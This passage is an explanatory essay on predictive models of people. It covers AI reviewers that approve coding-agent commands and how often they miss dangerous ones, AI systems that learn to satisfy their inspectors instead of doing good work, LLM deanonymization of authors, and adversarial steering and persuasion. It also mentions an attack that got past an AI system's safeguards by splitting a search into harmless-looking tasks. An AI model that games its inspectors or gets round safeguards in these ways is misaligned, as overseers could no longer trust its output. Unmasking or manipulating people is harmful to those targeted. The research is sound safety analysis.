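*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes staying close to a cautious imitator instead, one that gives an action zero probability if any plausible model does. But this imitator may keep needing human help.

Small errors can also compound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recount Ross and Bagnell's result that if an imitator errs with probability ε in situations the person would reach, its expected number of errors over T steps can be as high as T²ε. This is because one mistake can lead to a situation the person never faced, where the imitator has nothing to copy and may keep making mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell found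 a training method that reduces the bound to Tε if the imitator can roughly recover from its mistakes. Letting the imitator ask the person for help during use also addresses the problem, because the person can show it what to do in the new situation.

### Coding agents and the overseer's own mistakes

Even a perfect prediction of the overseer's judgment repeats the overseer's mistakes. Coding agents provide the best evidence of how serious this is. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can ask users to approve risky commands, and in 2026 both companies introduced a model that can answer for the user. OpenAI calls its version, Auto-review, "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits on what the agent may do without approval stay the same.

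In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user, who therefore answered 3 questions instead of 720.

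The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, which Trębacz and colleagues report as a measure of usability. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so this figure is not evidence of good judgment. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did something harmful that went beyond its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

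Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then judges whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that reducing needless blocks meant missing more dangerous actions. A quick first stage, set to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage reconsidered the flagged actions, needless blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%, a rough figure because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns control to the user.

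Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also compares the reviewer with people. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less careful as they went on, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

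The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, and Anthropic has a product to promote. But the gap is so large that accounting for both would probably not reverse it.

A model trained to copy the testers' clicks would have learned to approve most of the dangerous commands. The reviewer did better because it applies written rules about harm and consent. Its predictions are closer to what users would endorse on reflection than to what they choose in a hurry. Users can judge more carefully when Claude presents plans for approval, since they reject 39% of them. A developer who wants to predict careful judgments should collect them in similar conditions.

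Inattention can also cancel the benefit of a higher threshold. In the invented day of 10,000 actions, at a threshold of 50%, the overseer receives 50 actions, 30 of them unwanted. An overseer who catches 17% of those stops 5, so 80 unwanted actions get through in total. At a threshold of 99%, the overseer receives 1,000 actions, 20 times as many, and 76 of them are unwanted. If the overseer's catch rate falls to 5%, they stop only about 4, and 81 get through.

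### When the system models its own inspector

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) raise a different problem in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which is that human checks are less informative when an AI system models people. They imagine an advanced AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. The system's designers test it on invented cities, and the results look good. If the system knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also models what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has learned what its inspectors like.

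Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and inspectors pass 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%. Now suppose the system models the inspectors so well that its bad designs also pass 90% of the time. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 60%, the same as before the inspection, so the inspectors learn nothing about a design's quality by inspecting it.

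Avoiding human models would not completely remove this problem. Designers who reject bad-looking results and adjust the system until its results look right also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people inspect the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

They also warn that knowledge of people makes manipulation easier, and that programming errors may do more harm in a system that represents human values. For example, an error that reversed the sign of the objective could cause a system built to satisfy people to make them miserable, whereas the same error in a system built to solve puzzles would only make it fail at puzzles. Another risk they list is that a detailed enough simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally.

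The main reply is that useful systems can hardly avoid modeling people. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves acknowledge that a transit network is for human passengers, that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them, and that nobody knows how to specify complex tasks fully without referring to what people want. Another reply is that people may need to oversee how a system reasons, and a system that learns from this oversight will learn about its overseers. Language models already learn from human writing, so it is largely too late to keep them from modeling people.

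The argument still matters for testing such systems. If a system chooses by predicting what a person will approve, asking that person whether its choices look good is a weak test. In chess, the Stockfish engine provides a better test because it can measure whether a move was good without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic keeps the reviewer partly independent by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that they can't persuade it to approve a command. Where possible, developers should also check results that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether the deleted files were needed.

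### Predicting a group's decision

The overseer can also be a group. Christiano mentions a possible "democracy-in-the-loop", in which the system predicts what the whole group would decide. A language model could also vote on each member's behalf.

Counting many votes cancels random errors. Suppose 550 of 1,000 members support a proposal, and each member's representative independently has a 20% chance of voting against that member's view. The expected count is 0.8 × 550 + 0.2 × 450 = 530 in favor, and the result matches the members' majority about 99% of the time.

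When digital twins vote on people's behalf, the errors they share don't cancel out. In Toubia and colleagues' survey, about 45% of people refused a risky vaccine, but only 4% of their digital twins did. In a vote that needed a two-thirds majority, the twins would have approved a vaccine that the people themselves would have blocked. Twins' answers also tend to vary less than people's, so using twins as representatives could make minorities look smaller than they are. Polling a random sample of members on each decision would reveal errors as large as the one about the vaccine.

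Members of a real group hear arguments, bargain and sometimes change their minds. An AI representative that predicts each member's present answer leaves out this discussion and any changes it might cause, as a poll would.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors often have to decide for a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. Most people never write instructions for this situation, and existing instructions often don't cover the choice that has to be made, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments on both sides. A surrogate, often a close relative, then usually makes the decision, and in many countries must choose what the patient would have chosen.

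*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this duty, called substituted judgment, into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should follow the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question, which surrogates got wrong in about a third of cases in a systematic review the paper cites.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, their values and their preferences in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler argued that, for an average person, the predictor could be at least as accurate as surrogates.

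Matching surrogates' average accuracy is a low bar, because a model can do it by predicting what most patients would choose. If 70% of similar patients would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicts refusal does slightly better than the surrogates in the review. But it is wrong about every patient in the other 30%, including some whose spouses would have known they wanted the treatment.

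Critics object on grounds of autonomy as well as accuracy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the patient's own values should guide the decision, rather than correlations with race, age or income. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded to this objection by proposing a P4, a language model fine-tuned on data about the individual patient, such as social media posts. They hope it would also relieve surrogates who agonize over having sole responsibility.

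As its title indicates, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalized version too. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proposal's supporters review the published criticisms. They accept that some have weight but don't consider them reasons against developing a P4. The P4 was still only a proposal then, so nobody could compare its accuracy with that of surrogates.

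Results from digital twins suggest caution about P4s. A twin needs records on the subject it is asked about, and few people post about ventilators or feeding tubes. Di Cursi and colleagues' models, which used Facebook posts, often made unusual people look average. A P4 could therefore sound like the patient but predict what most people want, which is the problem the autonomy objection described.

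Accuracy would not settle the dispute either, because a correct prediction may rest on correlations that the patient would never have accepted as reasons, and some patients might prefer a spouse's imperfect choice to a program's better guess. A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient about an uncertain case the way a coding agent can ask its user. Researchers can test a predictor only on people who are still able to answer, and they could also ask those people whether they want one used on their behalf.

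## What others can do with an accurate model of a person

A program that predicts an unconscious patient's wishes should serve the patient, but other people can use a model of someone for their own purposes. After helping to build models of individual chess players, McIlroy-Young worked with Kleinberg and other colleagues on *Mimetic Models* (2022), which sets out the ethical questions such models raise. A mimetic model is a model of a particular person that can act as that person would in new situations. Unlike most deepfakes, which show a fixed performance, it can respond to whoever is interacting with it.

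The framework has four roles. The target is the person the model imitates, the creator builds the model, the operator decides how to use it, and the interactor plays against it, talks to it or watches it. People can use such a model to prepare for meeting the target or to replace the target, and targets can use models of themselves to act on their own behalf.

### Rehearsing against next week's opponent

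Suppose Nina will play Omar in a chess tournament next week. Omar, the target, has hundreds of games on a public site. A coaching company, the creator, fine-tunes a model on them. Nina's coach, the operator, runs a strong engine against the model overnight to look for weaknesses. Nina, the interactor, then plays practice games against the model and takes moves back to see what else Omar might do.

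The coach finds a trap. Nina's expected score is 0.80 if Omar falls into it and 0.45 if he doesn't, while a quiet alternative is worth 0.55. If p is the probability that Omar falls into the trap, setting it is worth

0.80p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.35p,

which beats the quiet move when p is above about 29%. A population model estimates that 20% of players at Omar's rating would fall for it, so without further information Nina should play the quiet move. The model of Omar puts the probability at 50%, which makes the trap worth 0.625.

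That estimate may be wrong. An engine that tries thousands of lines against the model will find the model's errors as well as Omar's weaknesses. If Omar is no more likely than other players to fall for the trap, Nina will score 0.52 on average, less than she would have with the quiet move.

Players have always studied their opponents' published games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say a model differs because it does the generalizing from those games and can predict Omar's moves in positions Omar has never faced. They leave open whether this beats ordinary preparation. The best evidence that it could comes from the team chess experiments, where a program scored 62.5% by setting traps alone. That program had an exact model of how the opposing junior player chose moves, though, and nobody has an exact model of Omar.

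Omar loses whatever Nina gains, and he may not know the model exists. The contest is fairer if both players have a model than if only one can afford it. Omar could also build a model of himself and look for the trap first.

A job interview is different because both sides can gain. A candidate who rehearses with a model of the interviewer may learn which relevant experience to mention, or how to charm the interviewer into overlooking a lack of it. The candidate can try fifty approaches on the model without revealing anything, whereas a real interview allows only one attempt and requires the candidate to reveal something in order to learn something. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expect people to find such rehearsal even more troubling before a first date, where the other person assumes that both are getting to know each other. But current digital twins capture so little of what distinguishes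 one person from others that a candidate would probably learn mostly what interviewers in general like.

### Naming the writer

Informed observers often guess which strong chess player is using an anonymous account from the openings played, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues noted when they introduced their system for recognizing players. Such a system makes similar guesses possible for thousands of ordinary players, including those who keep a second account to practice in private.

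Language models can now do this with writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Texts | Share with the author named correctly |
|---|---|
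| 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference | 55% |
| Peer reviews from Nature journals | 78% |
| Research preprints (at least one author named) | 46% |
| Comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year (username) | 69% |

The conference had never published its reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model can't have memorized who wrote them. The other texts appeared after the model's training data ended.

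Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing a model has probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. More reasoning narrows this gap somewhat. For Reddit users that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar users, it was 88% at the lowest effort and 89% at the highest.

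People who have written too little for a model to recognize their style may still be identifiable from what they mention. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that summarizes the clues in someone's posts, such as jobs, places and interests, and searches the web for a match. They tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

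These users had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden. In a different experiment, on Reddit users who discuss films, matching became much easier as small clues accumulated. Lermen and colleagues split each person's posts into two profiles and tried to match them by the films they mentioned. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were right, it matched 3.1% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

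In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft, and also from a college application essay written 15 years earlier. *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), published by Semafor, reports that Semafor journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from a book Chivers published in 2019. That is a weaker test, because the model may have been trained on the book.

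Claude did not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names, but it sometimes named other people in their circle, perhaps because friends pick up each other's writing habits. A wrong name can also do harm. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. If the same rate held for an employer who used it to identify who wrote anonymous complaints, 13 of every 100 people named with that confidence would not have written the complaint.

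### Steering choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could use a learned model of human choice to steer people. For each of three tasks, they trained a neural network to predict what people would do next from what had happened so far. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second program, the adversary. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning and controlled what the simulated person saw or won. Finally, they tried the adversary on new people.

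In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares, either of which might carry a reward. The adversary had to get them to prefer one square, the target, while placing exactly 25 rewards on each. It rewarded the target until the person had settled on it, then placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If the person had a 10% chance of choosing it on those trials, they would find only two or three of its 25 rewards. The 157 people tested chose the target 70% of the time.

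The second task asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it got no information about how each person was responding. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The method can also serve people instead of exploiting them. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained a version to make both players' earnings equal, it produced a smaller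 gap than either of the others.

The adversary's success depended on the quality of the model. In simulations of the first task, the adversary trained against the model of people drew 76.4% of that model's choices to the target. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm drew only 58.1%. The first adversary's rate fell to 70% with real people, who differ from the model.

These experiments show that an operator who controls every reward can steer people's choices when they have little at stake. They don't show how much of the effect required a learned model, because Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with an even split, not with a simple handwritten schedule that rewards the target early. The networks were population models that adapted to each person's choices during the task, so the experiments don't show what an adversary could do with years of someone's records.

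### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Two large experiments from 2025 seem to disagree about whether AI persuades people better when it knows about them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a political or social question with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. That means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

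In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving the models personal information increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and the increase was less than one point for every method tested.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two figures make different comparisons. The 81.2% combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, while the 0.43 points compares AI with AI. Salvi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without personal data, and it raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%.

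That is still a large effect, but it is much less certain. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the difference between the versions was barely significant (P = 0.04). Small studies that barely reach significance tend to overestimate effects. Human debaters did slightly worse with the personal data than without it, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The conversations also differed in length. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so knowing which argument to pick may have helped a lot. In the British experiments, the conversations averaged seven turns, and any model could learn about people from what they wrote. The most effective instruction there, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. A model that already persuades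 people with many facts may gain little from knowing their age or party. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which may be a more serious problem than personalization.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also found a small and inconsistent benefit. Participants read short charity appeals and could donate some of a ten-cent bonus. In the second of two studies, appeals tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones. In the first study, tailored appeals did not raise more. When GPT-4.5 tailored its appeals to the wrong kind of reader, participants in both studies found them less persuasive than its generic ones. A persuader with a poor model of the target may therefore do better with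 a generic appeal.

None of these experiments used a model fitted to one person's record. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest when they trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then sent the reply with the highest prediction. Adding personal data to the reward model increased persuasion by less than a point, but the data consisted of a person's opinion, reasons and a few background facts, not years of their messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalization, so there is little other evidence on how much it helps.

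### Doing someone's job, or posing as them

In an example from McIlroy-Young and colleagues, an online tutoring company has one tutor whom every parent asks for. The company builds a model of the tutor to fill in on sick days, then wonders whether it still needs the tutor, and finally whether it needs any of the others. Unlike most automation, which replaces people who do a general task, this kind threatens people who are valued for their own way of doing it.

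How a model of a person affects that person's income depends partly on who owns the model. Suppose a chess coach gives 20 lessons a week at $100 each. Students start buying 300 practice sessions a week with a model of the coach, at $10 each, and half the coach's students switch to it, leaving the coach with 10 lessons a week. If the coach owns the model, the coach now earns $4,000 a week instead of $2,000. If a chess site owns it, the coach earns $1,000 and the site earns $3,000.

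The example is hypothetical, but employers are in a good position to build such models. A company may have years of an employee's messages, documents and decisions. These are much closer to what the model would have to produce than a digital twin's survey answers. Still, an employer who only wants the work done well has little reason to copy one employee's mistakes, and would probably train a general model on everyone's best work. Employees could then lose work to a system that learned from them, even if none of them were recognizable in it. Game companies have already faced lawsuits for using athletes' statistics and likenesses without consent or payment.

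People may also want models of themselves, for example to answer email. This saves the sender time, but a thank-you note means less if the recipient suspects that a program wrote it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether it is deceptive to make such a model more polite than the person it imitates. If the model reproduces that person's rudeness or bias, it can expose many more people to it than the person could reach alone.

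An impostor could use the same kind of model to pose as a trusted person through a long exchange, whereas a conventional phishing message only has to convince the recipient on one reading. Imitations of volunteers' replies were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances, so an impostor is more likely to fool a customer or a new colleague than a close friend. But an urgent request for payment may not need to sound much like the person if the recipient has no time to think.

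### When people believe a wrong model

A model of a person can damage their reputation by doing something they would never do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that this danger can grow as models improve, because people are more likely to believe a model's mistakes when it is usually accurate.

A more accurate model of a person can create more false beliefs about them if viewers are more likely to believe its errors. Suppose a crude model misrepresents someone in 40% of its answers, and viewers believe 10% of those. That produces four false beliefs per 100 answers. If a better model misrepresents the person in only 10% of its answers, but viewers believe 80% of those, it produces eight.

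The risk is greatest where nobody can check the model's prediction. In 1975, Bobby Fischer forfeited the world chess championship to Anatoly Karpov. Someone could have models of the two play the match, but there is no record to compare the result with. Fiction already leads people to attribute invented words to real people. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the advice "Follow the money", which a screenwriter had invented for the film about it.

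Errors can also harm whole groups. If models of many people from one group share a flaw, an audience may mistake it for a trait of the group. Digital twins' answers about the risky vaccine showed that they do share flaws, and a company that relied on them could wrongly conclude that its customers had few objections.

### What the law covers

France has a law aimed at models of how particular people decide. Article 33 of its 2019 justice reform forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The country's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or let litigants choose a favorable court. The law protects decisions even when no one's face or voice is copied, but it covers only people who work in the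 courts, so it would not help Omar.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their behavior, preferences or performance at work. Fine-tuning a model on a named player's games or an employee's messages would fit this definition. A company that does this needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. People can object to some kinds of profiling and ask the company to erase their data.

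The GDPR doesn't cover every use of such a model. Its rule on automated decisions applies only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no human is meaningfully involved. Someone who asks a model for advice and then decides may fall outside that rule. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities, which could include building a model at home to prepare for a date. It doesn't protect the dead, so it would not restrict a model of Fischer.

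Recent American laws on digital replicas mostly cover how people look and sound. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. California's 2024 laws define a digital replica as a highly realistic electronic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. One of these laws limits contracts that let a company use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person. The tutor's situation is similar, but the law applies only if the replica has the tutor's face or voice. It would not cover a text-only model with the tutor's explanations, jokes and way of correcting mistakes. Copyright doesn't help here either, since it generally protects particular works and not the style in which someone writes or plays.

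The EU's AI Act bans some harmful uses of AI, whatever data they rely on. It forbids deliberately manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's choices and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This might cover an adversary that drew someone into ruinous gambling, but it would not cover one that got them to prefer the left-hand square. The act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but this requirement doesn't extend to telling them whose behavior the system imitates, or to telling the person being imitated.

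### Which safeguards work

Researchers have tested defenses against identification more than any others, and the results are discouraging. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on interview transcripts that got past an AI system's safeguards by splitting the search into harmless-looking tasks. Rewriting a text with AI before posting it helps only partly. Removing names and links did not protect most of the Hacker News users.

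Sharing less seems to help. People who had mentioned fewer films were much harder to match, and models could not name writers they had never encountered. But deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. A model of one person may be easier to erase if the developer stores it separately. For example, a chess player's style vector would be simple to delete, although the shared adapters it draws on may still reflect that player's games.

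Consent is harder to test, and it protects people less than it might seem to, because data from people who agree can make it easier to model someone who has refused. Killer Instinct players train their own Shadows, so they agree to be modeled and control the data. Omar doesn't have that choice. Even if he removed most of his games, a method like Maia4All could still model him from the few that remained, because it has already learned from other players.

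The debates with GPT-4 suggest that disclosing the use of an AI may do little to weaken its arguments. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 realized that their opponent was an AI. Across all the debates, people who believed this moved further toward their opponent's view than people who thought they were debating a person. Salvi and colleagues warn that the belief may not have caused the difference, because people might have guessed that an opponent was an AI from the quality of its arguments. When they adjusted for what people believed, GPT-4 with personal data still had a large advantage over human debaters. The debates didn't test the warning that Omar or the interviewer would need, that the other person has been practicing on a model of them.

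A tournament could make competition fairer by forbidding models of named opponents or by giving every player the same models. A ban would be hard to enforce, because players prepare at home and the games are public. Equal access would remove Nina's advantage over Omar, but it would also let every other player use models of them both.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit to look for signs that someone designed a schedule of rewards to manipulate people. They replace the large network that predicts choices with one small enough for researchers to analyze how rewards push it toward a choice. An outside auditor would still need to know which rewards people received and when, and the company that runs the system usually holds that record.
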